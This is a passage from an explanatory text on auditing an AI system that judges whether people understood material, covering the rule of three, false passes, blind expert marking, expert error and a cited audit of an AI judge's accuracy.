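Under the statistical *rule of three*, if n random checks find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here, that would mean up to about 62 false passes among the 6,200. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the experts would have to examine about 3,000 people and find no false passes.

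An audit of one course doesn't necessarily apply to the next. If only 30 of 100 readers in the next course had understood, the same AI system would pass 27 of them and 14 of the other 70, so about a third of its passes would be false. Auditing only the passes also misses the six people who failed despite having understood. To find such cases, the experts need to check a sample of the failures too.

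Mixing passes and failures together also helps because experts who know that the AI system has passed everyone they see may be inclined to agree with it. The experts should mark without seeing the system's verdicts or reasons. They should also examine readers soon after the original examination, before the readers forget the material or learn more of it.

Above all, the audit assumes that the experts are right. If they miss a quarter of the false passes and wrongly reject 5% of the people who have understood, then in the sample of 300 they would catch about 29 of the 39 false passes and wrongly reject about 13 other people. They would estimate the false-pass rate at 14%, close to the true 13% only because the two kinds of error nearly offset each other. If the AI system later improved until it made no false passes, the same experts would still report about 5%. Missing a quarter of the false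 passes also weakens the rule of three, since finding none in 300 would then allow a true rate of up to about 1.3% rather than 1%.

The university can measure some of these errors by having two experts examine the same people separately. The experts may agree because the same fluent phrases impressed them both, so the university should also compare their verdicts with what the people can later do without help.

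Real audits can fall short of this standard. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment*, an expert checked an AI judge's verdicts against a program's source code. The expert found that 93 of 120 verdicts were correct for the first version of a specification and 109 of 120 for the final one, so the judge's accuracy varied with the material even within one project. The expert had access to assessments that an AI system had prepared, so the audit wasn't fully independent of AI.
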